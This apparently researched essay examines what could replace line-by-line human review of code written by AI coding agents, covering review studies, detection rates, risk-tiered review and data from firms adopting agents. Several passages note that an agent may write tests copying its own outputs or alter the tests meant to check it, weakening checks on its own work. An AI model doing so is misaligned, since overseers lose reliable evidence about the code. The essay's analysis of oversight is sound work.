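# What should replace line-by-line human review of agent-written code

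## What code review does and what a replacement must do

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. The practice began with formal inspections, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. A group met and went through new code line by line, which caught faults but was slow and hard to schedule. At most companies now, a colleague instead reads the edited lines on a screen, writes comments, and approves the change or asks for more work. Bacchelli and Bird called this modern code review in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013).

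That arrangement only works if people can read code about as fast as others write it. The software engineer Addy Osmani calls this "a happy accident of relative speed" in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write, run and repair code by itself. Coding agents have ended the balance between reading and writing because they now write more code than their users' colleagues can read.

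Some proposed replacements for line-by-line review keep a human reviewer but have them read only some of the code, or give them a summary. Others replace the reviewer with a second AI system, or rely on tests, comparison with a trusted program, or mathematical proof. Another moves the human's review earlier, to a written description of what the program should do. Knowing what line-by-line review did helps in judging any of these proposals.

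### How a change reaches the shared program

A programmer edits a private copy of the program, then submits the edits with a short description. Together these are called a change, or a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. Automatic checks run on the change, and reviewers read it and comment. The author revises it and uploads a new version, and this repeats until a reviewer approves. The author can then merge the change, which means accepting it into the version of the program that everyone shares.

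Google requires review of almost every code change, and approval has three parts. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone Google has certified in the programming language confirms that the code follows good style. One person usually covers all three. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing changes.

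A reviewer mostly sees a diff, which shows the old and new text with additions and deletions marked. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes the rest of the screen in Google's tool: the author's description of the change, the results of automatic analysis and tests, other people's comments, and a colored margin that shows which lines at least one test has run. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* lists three ways to finish a review: comment, approve, or request changes.

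Line-by-line review is a norm that review tools don't enforce. Google's guide tells reviewers to "look at every line of code" they have to review and make sure they understand what all of it does. It lets them sometimes skim generated code, which is sensible when the code comes from a mechanical generator whose rules someone has already checked, but much less so when it comes from a coding agent.

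### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers about why they review code. Their fairly long list of motives includes finding better solutions and sharing ownership of the code. Later writers, including Monperrus (2026) in *The End of Code Review*, tend to reduce the list to four purposes: finding defects, keeping the code to common standards, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing.

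Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code. Of the programmers, 44% gave it as their first reason, and almost all the managers mentioned it. These figures don't measure how often reviewers find defects.

Standards cover naming, layout, readable structure and the removal of dead code, and 39% of the programmers put improvements of this kind first. These improvements are close to the original purpose of code review at Google. One of the company's first employees, who introduced review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary.

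Code review spreads knowledge because a reviewer who has read a change also knows something about that part of the program. All but one of the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought this up without being asked. Team awareness is a similar purpose, with more emphasis on control. Managers told the researchers that nobody should be able to "secretly" make changes that might break the code. Only 8% and 9% of the programmers put these two purposes first.

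A replacement could serve the first two purposes without any person learning anything, since a machine can find defects and enforce naming rules. The other two concern what people know, so an automated check doesn't serve them if nobody reads its results. Monperrus argues that agents can take over all four, and proposes that agents write explanations and architectural summaries whenever a change merges. He grants that informal talk between colleagues would have to happen elsewhere, such as during pair programming.

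Review also makes a second person accountable for a change, because they have approved it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey of what developers expect of code review, describes it as a way to distribute responsibility within a team and notes that automated tools "cannot themselves bear responsibility".

### When the author is an agent

The most obvious difference is the amount of code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At 24 lines per change, the median at Google, that is roughly 400 to 800 changes a week from one person, while the median reviewer in the Google logs handled four a week.

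A reviewer can ask a human author why they wrote the code one way and not another. Agents also produce reasoning as they work, but Osmani points out that it is rarely kept with the diff. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the purpose of code that no person may have looked at before.

Code review also affects who is held responsible when code fails. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that puts 1 / 0 into a university's enrollment software. A developer skims the diff and approves it, the program fails, and a student cannot enroll. The model produced the fault, but nobody can discipline a model or ask it to make amends. Osmani's rule is that whoever clicks merge owns the result. GitHub partly treats a person who assigns a task to its agent, Copilot, as an author of the resulting change. That person cannot approve the change, just as authors on GitHub cannot approve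 their own.

Contracts and products do not always follow that rule. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with their terms of service. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does the evaluating itself and records the outcome as an approval. GitHub has moved in the same direction with two settings. One lets administrators remove the requirement that a person approve before automated jobs run on the Copilot coding agent's work (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The other, which is off by default, lets them count the AI reviewer's approval toward the number a change needs (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

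Programmers have given up reading code once before. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN compiler took over the work of translating programs into machine instructions, which people had done by hand. Checking every instruction it produced soon became impractical, so programmers came to rely on proofs, standard test suites and comparisons between compilers. Ferris and Bonilla draw this parallel with coding agents, but note that a compiler starts from a precise text, whereas an agent has to guess what a loose request means and may alter the tests meant to check it.

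### A function that loses a cent

A very small program is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function that divides a restaurant bill. It should take a total in whole cents and a number of people, n, and return what each person pays. The agent's first version, in the programming language Python, is this:

```
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

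The double slash divides and rounds down, so everyone pays the same whole number of cents. For 100 cents and three people, the result is 33, 33 and 33, which is one cent short. In general, the function loses the remainder of the division, which can be anything from 0 to n − 1 cents. A correct version would distribute the leftover cents, for instance as 34, 33 and 33.

Most reviewers would spot this fault in two lines of code, but many would miss it in two thousand. The usual way to catch a fault without reading the code is a test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. A test that checks whether split(90, 3) returns 30, 30 and 30 would pass without revealing the fault. A test that splits 100 cents among three people would reveal it, if whoever wrote the test knew the right answer.

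In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. In these tests, it is the list of expected numbers that someone typed in. If the agent also writes the tests and copies the expected numbers from its own program's output, the tests will check for 33, 33 and 33 and pass every time. Mistakes that author and checker tend to make together are called correlated errors, and a second check that shares them adds little. An oracle can also check the wrong thing. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that an operator without formal software training had built through coding agents. Several of the platform's monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.

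Any oracle relies on some idea of what the program must do, and a specification states that idea. "Divide the bill among n people" is a specification in ordinary language, but it is too loose to exclude the faulty version. The condition "the shares must add up to the total" excludes it. A formal specification states such conditions in logic, precisely enough for a machine to check a program against them. Someone still has to think of the conditions and settle what the request left open, such as who pays the extra cent and what should happen when n is zero.

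The same two questions apply to each proposal in the following sections: would it have stopped this version of split, and could a person have refused the code?

### When an approval means something

A recorded approval shows that an authorized person approved the change but, as Farrag and Saber stress, not what that person understood. Here, an approval counts as meaningful if the person would probably have withheld it had the change been bad. We can't establish this from a single approval, because it depends on what the person would have done with a different change. But over many changes, we can measure how often a check stops the bad ones.

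Let p be the share of bad changes among all those that authors submit. Let d be the detection rate, the share of bad changes that the check stops, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of good changes that it stops by mistake. Bad changes that get through then make up p(1 − d) of the total, and good changes that get through make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of bad changes among the approved ones is

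p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are bad, p is 10%. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might have d = 2% and f = 1%. This reviewer stops 2 bad changes and 9 good ones and approves the other 989, of which 98 (9.9%) are bad, barely below the 10% with no review. A reviewer who actually checks the changes might have d = 70% and f = 5%. This reviewer stops 70 bad changes and 45 good ones and approves the other 885, of which 30 (3.4%) are bad.

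The value of a review depends on the gap between d and f. If the two are equal, the formula gives back p. For example, a reviewer who rejected 30% of changes at random would look strict, but the approved code would be no better than the code submitted. An average detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. A reviewer who detects 70% of faults might catch nearly every crash but almost none of the bugs that lose cents, so their approval would be meaningful only for crashes.

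Monperrus argues that human review of agent-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than anyone will put in. This is plausible, but the only source he cites for it dates from 2015, well before coding agents, so it gives no value of d for agent-written code.

A reviewer also needs time to look and the power to refuse. On GitHub, a request for changes doesn't block a merge unless the project has a rule that makes it binding, and administrators can merge without any approval. Suppose that the careful reviewer reads just as carefully as before, but colleagues override half of the refusals, good and bad alike. The share of bad changes that are stopped (d) falls to 35%, the share of good changes that are stopped (f) falls to 2.5%, and the share of bad changes in the merged code doubles from 3.4% to 6.9%.

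The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber note that coding agents are not on the high-risk list, but the requirement fits the people who review agents' code reasonably well. A reviewer who must sign off on an agent's work without time and authority ends up in what Elish, whom Farrag and Saber cite, called a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

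## How many defects human reviewers find

The approval formula requires a detection rate, d, which most well-known studies of code review do not provide. Calculating d requires knowing how many defects the code contained, including those the reviewer missed, and nobody knows that in an ordinary project. Most researchers have measured something related instead, such as the comments reviewers write, the bugs programmers fix after a release, or what programmers say about their latest review. A few have planted defects in code and recorded who found them, which does measure d, but only for the defects they chose and in an artificial setting.

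### Inspections at IBM

The highest rates come from the formal inspections that modern review replaced. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) recommends a team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from another project. Each member first studies the material and checklists of common errors alone. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, explains the program piece by piece, covering all of its logic and following every branch at least once. When someone sees an error, the moderator records it with its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution. Afterward the author repairs the errors and the moderator checks the repairs. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

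Inspections were slow, with teams covering about 125 lines of systems code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Fagan limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At these rates, a thousand lines take each member almost 15 hours and a team of four about 59, and repairs add about 16 more. Teams inspected business applications four to six times faster. Fagan argued that inspections saved time overall, since an error costs 10 to 100 times more to repair late in a project than early on.

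Fagan's main measure, error detection efficiency, is the same as d, the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product before the inspection. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected its design and then its code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found 8 more per thousand, and none appeared in six months of use, so the inspections caught 38 of 46, or 82%. In one case from systems programming, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors.

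Both figures probably overstate what reading code achieves. They combine design and code inspections, and Fagan noted that in the systems case each kind alone found less than 66%. The totals also include only errors that someone eventually noticed. Fagan warned that the IBM results could not represent every situation.

Unlike inspections, modern review has no moderator, and nobody explains the code aloud. Sadowski and colleagues found that most changes at Google received no comments other than the approval. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More* that modern review dropped the structure and checks that had kept inspections reliable, and that theories about inspections do not transfer directly to it. The 82% that four trained people found with a lot of time is therefore a poor estimate of what one colleague finds in a pull request.

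### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird compared what Microsoft's programmers expected from review with what they got. They randomly sampled 200 discussions with at least two comments each from the company's review tool and sorted all 570 comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common motive for review, but only 78 comments (14%) were about defects, making them the fourth most common of nine categories. Code improvements came first with 165 comments (29%), followed by questions and answers about what a change was for.

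Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a corner case the author had overlooked. Five were about security. Some interviewees complained that reviewers looked only for easy errors, and one had often seen people comment on formatting while missing security problems. The cent that `split` loses is an easy corner case, so these reviewers would have had a fair chance of catching it in a small change.

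Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of deeper comments to reviewers' lack of understanding. The programmers they surveyed said finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review. According to the survey, reviewers who know the files give more detailed comments and find subtler defects.

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) give a very similar figure, also from Microsoft, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a two-page summary of a talk. About 15% of review comments indicate a possible defect, and at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. The three conclude that reviews often do not find functional defects serious enough to block a change. Monperrus cites the paper as evidence that human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs, and to support his claim that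 they rubber-stamp agent-written code.

The share of comments that point out defects can't support either claim. Suppose reviewers write 60 comments, of which 9 (15%) point out real defects. They found 90% of the defects if the code contained 10, but only 9% if it contained 100. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a rebuttal on the software blog Entropic Thoughts, makes the same objection and adds that if reviews had four comments each, more than half of them would have flagged a defect. That is slightly too high (if the defect comments fall at random, 48% of reviews get at least one), but a process that flagged a possible defect in almost half of all changes would still be useful.

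Surveys have a similar problem. Sadowski and colleagues asked engineers at Google about the review of a change they had recently submitted. All 44 who replied agreed that code review at Google is valuable, but only 2 said that the comments on their change had found a bug. That is 4.5%, an estimate of p × d, the share of changes that were bad and that the reviewer caught. If one change in ten had a bug, d would be about 45%; if one in three did, about 14%. With only two positive answers, even the 4.5% is very uncertain. The survey shows that engineers value review for reasons other than the bugs it finds.

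### Review and defects after release

If reviewers catch many defects, then well-reviewed code should have fewer of them after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for this pattern in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects that programmers fixed in it during the six months after release. They then fitted a regression of the form

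y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here y is the number of defects in a component, each x is one of its properties, and each β is the estimated effect of that property when the others stay the same. The properties included size, complexity, earlier defects and the number of authors, as well as measures of review.

The first of these was coverage, the share of a component's changes that anyone had reviewed. It helped explain the defects in only two of the four releases, and the counts for Qt show how unstable the result is. In version 5.0.0, 18% of the fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others, but the difference was not significant. In version 5.1.0, the figures were 11% and 35%, a significant difference. Once the regression accounted for the other properties, however, coverage helped explain defects in 5.0.0 but not in 5.1.0.

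McIntosh and colleagues then looked at how much reviewers had participated, using only the fully reviewed components. They excluded VTK because too few of its components qualified. In the other three releases, components had more defects when more of their changes had gone through without discussion. In one release, defects also rose with the share of changes that only the author had approved, and in another with the share that reviewers had approved at more than 200 lines an hour. They estimated that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component would have five defects after release if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes. This is a worst case because they rounded every fraction up to the next whole defect.

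Poor review may not have caused these defects. For example, nine of the components with little review belonged to Qt's serial-port code, which its programmers started in an incubation area with lax rules before Qt adopted its review tool. Such young code might have had more bugs even with careful review.

A later team could not reproduce the result on participation, even with the original data. Their paper, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), also covers Google's Chrome browser. The regression explained almost the same share of the variation with and without the measures of review, while earlier defects, size and the number of authors predicted much more. Review could still be finding defects. If reviewers concentrate on the components they expect to be troublesome, those components can end up with as many defects as the rest, and the correlation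 won't show the benefit of review. We can't estimate d from project histories of this kind, and they give only weak evidence that review matters at all.

### Experiments with planted flaws

In an experiment, the researchers know which defects the code contains. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacations. Each participant received one of two versions at random, and neither version properly checked what users typed in. One contained SQL injection, a textbook flaw. It pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could rewrite the command by typing the right characters. The other accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering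 a negative one. The bill-splitting function has a similar gap, since it accepts a negative total.

The participants first reviewed the code without hearing anything about security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and those who had missed it could look again. Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants did not find it, so at most 86, or 59%, found it at all. The rate without a warning must be lower, because a significant portion of those who missed the flaw at first found it when they looked again. SQL injection was much easier to detect than the negative number, although the code on the screen contained everything needed to spot either one.

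The warning helped, which suggests that some reviewers know enough to find a flaw but are not looking for it. Fagan had already observed that people need teaching or prompting to find errors effectively. The 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues tested the effect of prompting on 150 participants, using code with two planted vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Of those three, one also had to work through a general security checklist, and another through a short checklist tailored to the change.

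Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times more likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist led to a significant further improvement, which is surprising for the tailored one, since the people who wrote it knew which flaws were in the code. In earlier experiments with formal inspections, some teams found more defects with a checklist and others found no difference.

The factor of eight alone doesn't give the detection rate. If it refers to probability, as the summary of the experiment puts it, at most 12.5% of unprompted reviews can have succeeded, because eight times any higher figure would exceed 100%. If it refers to odds, as analysts often report such results, a rise from 20% to 67% would also fit. Either way, how often reviewers detect security flaws depends heavily on whether anyone has mentioned security, and reviewers seldom raise the subject themselves.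 Only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, concerned possible security flaws, according to a study that the 2021 paper cites, and the five in Bacchelli and Bird's 570 comments are about the same share.

The experimental setting could have raised or lowered these rates. Participants knew that researchers would look at their work, and the 2022 instructions asked them to take it as seriously as possible. But they were reading unfamiliar code and could not ask its author questions.

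### Putting a measured rate into the formula

We can use the 59% from the 2021 experiment for d, though it is an upper limit. Of the same 1,000 changes, 100 are bad, and we keep the false-alarm rate f at 5%, which is an assumption because we have no figure for it from the experiment. The reviewer stops 59 bad changes and 45 good ones and approves the other 896, of which 41 (4.6%) are bad, compared with 10% without review.

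The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of bad changes for each good one. Dividing the bad changes that get through by the good ones that get through gives

odds after review = odds before review × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If a reviewer catches 59% of bad changes and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, review multiplies the odds that a change is bad by 0.43, a cut of a little more than half, however common bad changes are. If the reviewer catches only 12.5% of bad changes, the multiplier is 0.92, and 9.3% of approved changes are bad, compared with 10% without review. Approval from a reviewer who wasn't asked to look for security problems may therefore be very weak evidence that a change is secure, even if the reviewer read every line.

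*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.9% for the best AI reviewer on bugs from open-source projects. That figure can't be compared directly with the 59%, because the bugs are different and people have no comparable score on that benchmark. Human reviewers had caught half of the benchmark's open-source bugs, and the other half came to light only after the merge, a proportion the researchers chose.

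### Change size and reading speed

Advice on reading speed is fairly consistent. Fagan's teams inspected 150 lines of systems code an hour. McIntosh and colleagues took 200 lines an hour as the limit for a careful review, based on an earlier study of student programs. Entropic Thoughts cites a 2010 book for the claim that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, provided they read no more than about 50 lines in those ten minutes, or 300 an hour. The evidence that reviewers miss more defects when they read faster is weaker than this agreement suggests. In the open-source projects, hasty approval was associated with more defects in only one of three releases.

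Large changes also seem to get worse reviews. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors considered a smaller share of comments useful as the number of changed files grew, though the drop was noticeable only at 20 files or more. Familiarity with the code made a bigger difference. Authors found 33% of comments useful when reviewers were new to that part of the program, and 67% by the reviewers' third review of it. These figures measure whether authors considered comments useful, so they are only indirect evidence of what helps reviewers find defects.

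Coding agents make both problems worse. At 200 lines an hour, one colleague would need 50 to 100 hours to read a week's output from the developer whom Ferris and Bonilla cite, and a Fagan inspection at the rate for systems code would occupy roughly 15 to 30 people full-time. Few developers produce that much, but average output is rising too. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and lines per change by 106%, mostly because of agents. Together, these increases would roughly triple the amount of code to read. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

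Even if reviewers kept up, more bad changes would get through at the same detection rate. If the number of changes rises by 51% and the share of bad ones stays the same, the detection rate d has to rise from 59% to 73% to keep the number of bad merges the same. That is unlikely because changes are larger and reviewers have less time per line.

All of these rates come from code that people wrote, and d could be different for agent-written code. Bacchelli and Bird's findings on understanding give some reason to expect it to be lower. Reviewers do best when they know the files and understand the purpose of the change, and a team that merges thousands of lines of agent-written code a week will know less and less of its own program.

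Entropic Thoughts defends code review more firmly than any of the academic studies, but its author would be tempted to have people review only the most important 300 lines if a team produced more than about 300 per developer per day.

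## Keeping human readers for the riskiest changes

The mildest of the proposed replacements keeps human reviewers but has them read only the changes that could do serious or lasting damage. The rest merge as soon as they pass automatic checks, reach users in stages, and are rolled back if they cause problems.

### The case for rationing

A team that can't read every change is already rationing its attention, even if nobody has decided how. If reviewers have time to read 200 of this week's 1,000 changes properly, they can do that or skim all 1,000. Some bad changes do far more damage than others, so it matters which 200 they pick. A misspelled menu label does little harm and takes a minute to correct, but a faulty command that deletes customer records may lose the company its customers.

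If L is the loss when a bad change gets through, reading a change saves p × d × L on average, where p is again the share of bad changes and d is the detection rate. With p = 10% and d = 59% (the upper limit from the experiment with planted flaws), reading a change to a menu label with L = $20 saves $1.18, less than the reviewer's time costs. For a change to payment code with L = $50,000, it saves $2,950. Quick reversal strengthens the argument for reading only the riskiest changes, because it lowers L for changes the team can undo and leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

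In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) argues that the amount of review should depend on a change's risk. An edit to the documentation needs very little, while a dangerous change might need automatic analysis of the code, tests from both people and machines, security checks, review by the code's owner, and a trial release. Bhati opposes having a person read every line, because agents could then contribute no faster than people read. Bhati also opposes having one model approve another's code, because it is unclear what independent evidence would remain. Bhati bases this rule on other people's research and has not tested it.

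*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that ran short of reviewers, similarly recommends deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at. Osmani points out that the right approach also depends on the team, since someone working alone on a program that doesn't yet have users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a decade-old one.

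### A rule with three tiers

An online shop might sort its changes like this:

| Tier | Changes in this tier | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording, page layout, internal reports | Automatic checks pass, then release to everyone |
| Middle | Ordinary features that the team can switch off | Automatic checks pass, then release to 1% of users for a day before everyone else |
| High | Payments, login and permissions, deletion of stored data, tests, release tools, the tiering rule itself | Same as the middle tier, but an owner of the code first reads every line and approves |

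A program assigns the tier by looking at which files a change edits. A change that touches several tiers goes into the highest of them, and a change that fits none of the descriptions goes into the highest tier overall. Tests belong in the high tier because an agent that could edit them freely could weaken the checks on its own later work.

A staged release starts with a canary, a stage in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Monitoring software compares errors and response times in the two groups, and if the new version does worse, the team sends everyone back to the old one. This limits the damage from an obvious fault, but a rare fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the shop handles a million requests a day and a fault affects one request in 10,000. A canary with 1% of the traffic handles 10,000 requests in a day, so the chance of seeing at least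 one failure that day is about 63%, and a single failure is easy to mistake for noise.

Reverting a change restores the old program, but it doesn't bring back deleted records or make a leaked password secret again. Some faults also produce no symptoms for monitors to detect. For example, a login form that is open to SQL injection works normally until an attacker exploits it.

Whether a person reads the bill-splitting function depends on how the team has sorted its code by risk. If `split` is in the payment code folder, a reviewer reads its two lines and will probably notice the missing cent. Nobody reads it if it is in a folder of general arithmetic functions that someone has listed as low-risk. The function passes the test with 90 cents and three people, and a canary release wouldn't expose the bug either, because the function never crashes. Once someone notices the shortfall, the team can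 restore the old version within minutes, but that won't recover the money the restaurant has already lost.

### When a change lands in the wrong tier

If a tiering rule sends human readers a share s of the dangerous faults that automatic checks miss, and readers catch a share d of the faults they are sent, then they catch s × d of these faults. If the team can read 20% of its changes and d is 59%, it would catch 59% of the faults with a perfect rule (s = 100%). It would catch 53% with s = 90%, about 30% with s = 50%, and 12% with s = 20%, which is what it would catch by choosing changes at random. A tiering rule therefore helps only if s is larger than the share of changes that people read.

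A rule based on file names can fail because risky changes can occur in files where people don't expect them. Payment code may call a rounding function from a harmless-looking folder. A file of instructions for coding agents looks like documentation, but an edit to it can affect all the code those agents write afterward. Risk can also change after the merge, for example when someone starts using a previously harmless internal report to bill customers.

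If the agent chooses the tier, misunderstanding what a function is for may lead it both to write the wrong code and to call the change harmless. Developers also have a reason to understate risk. If high-tier changes wait two days and low-tier changes merge in minutes, they will look for ways to make their work count as low-tier, for instance by moving the sensitive part somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

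Assigning a risky change to a lower tier by mistake is worse than an ordinary oversight in review, because nobody had a chance to reject the change. In the lower tiers, people have approved only the rule, so they can only undo a particular change after it is made, and only if something draws their attention to it.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged changes within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

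The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Across the company, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. An AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The shares hide how much reviewing people still did. For every 100 changes before the mandate, the company later had 310, so the approximate numbers are:

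| | Before, out of 100 changes | After, out of 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed increased ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

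Approval without comments doesn't alone show that reviewers had stopped looking, since most changes at Google received no comments even before coding agents. It is harder to interpret when an AI reviewer has already passed the change, because people tend to rely on automated advice. Reviewers who engaged with AI-authored code seem to have taken it seriously. AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

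He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, and that its reviewers did not get faster. Among changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because fewer changes went through the slow queue.

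### Why flat reversals don't settle the question

If human review had been stopping many bad changes, one might expect more of them to reach users once people reviewed a smaller share. He et al. checked for this by counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end of the study period than at the beginning. AI-authored changes also did not seem to need extra repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

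This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It fits the view that AI reviewers made up for the missing people, and equally the view that the human reviewers had not been catching much in the first place. But it is also compatible with a considerable decline. The share of merged changes that a team later reverts is

b × v × w

where b is the share that are bad, v is the share of the bad ones that someone notices, and w is the share of those that the team repairs by reverting. If b is 4% and v and w are both 50%, the team reverts 1% of its changes. If b doubles to 8% and w falls to 25%, the team still reverts 1%.

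Both w and v could plausibly fall. An agent can write a repair in minutes, so a team may prefer to fix a faulty change rather than remove it along with everything built on it. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer at this company grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old defects or new ones. v could fall because a team that reads less of its code will probably notice fewer of the faults that don't cause crashes. A lost cent or an unexploited security hole can go unnoticed for years.

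Even if the revert rate stays the same, a team that makes three times as many changes reverts three times as many, and its users encounter three times as many faults of that kind. Reverts within a few months also can't show whether the code has become harder to maintain, and He and colleagues say their measures would miss this.

### Longer reviews at other firms

The company's experience could be unusual, since it had strong executive pressure and unlimited budgets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has a much broader sample. It uses data from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to track engineers' work, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The August version covers 718 firms. The November version covers 655 but has more recorded events, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

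Coding agents made developers at these firms more productive at writing code, but output did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revisions. The increase in revisions is some evidence against Monperrus's claim that human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp. However, all three measures exclude changes that nobody reviewed.

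*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports a similar gap at the release stage. Coding activity rose by as much as 180% with AI tools, but software releases rose by only 30%. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI work adds nothing without matching human work. This is consistent with a shortage of human attention, though review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it.

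### Unreviewed changes in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep their reviews public, so researchers can count the changes that nobody reviewed, but their counts differ widely. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared changes from the same projects over the same period in *On Autopilot?*. When a person submitted work done with an AI agent, 79% of the merged changes had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% for changes that people wrote without an agent. But when the agent submitted the change from its own account, only 1.3% of closed changes had no human response.

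Part of this gap may come from how Gao and colleagues counted reviews. They left out anything written by the account that submitted the change. A developer's comment on an agent's work therefore counts as outside review if the agent submitted the work, but the developer's reading of it doesn't count if they submitted it under their own name.

The same difficulty arises in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent examination. Agent-written changes therefore receive independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot does not count that developer, which is more sensible for this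 purpose because someone who has just asked for code and wants it merged does not provide an independent check.

Studies also disagree about the trend. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, and that by early 2026 the share had dropped close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. This suggests that projects were careless with agents at first and then grew stricter. But Yu and colleagues, whom they cite, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects are reviewing more changes but reviewing each one less thoroughly, which would also fit the growth in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied.

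### Whether anyone rationed by risk

A good tiering rule would reduce the share of changes that humans review, but so does a shortage of reviewer time. The two cases differ in which changes go unread. Under a good rule, the unread changes are harmless, and dangerous changes get at least as much attention as before.

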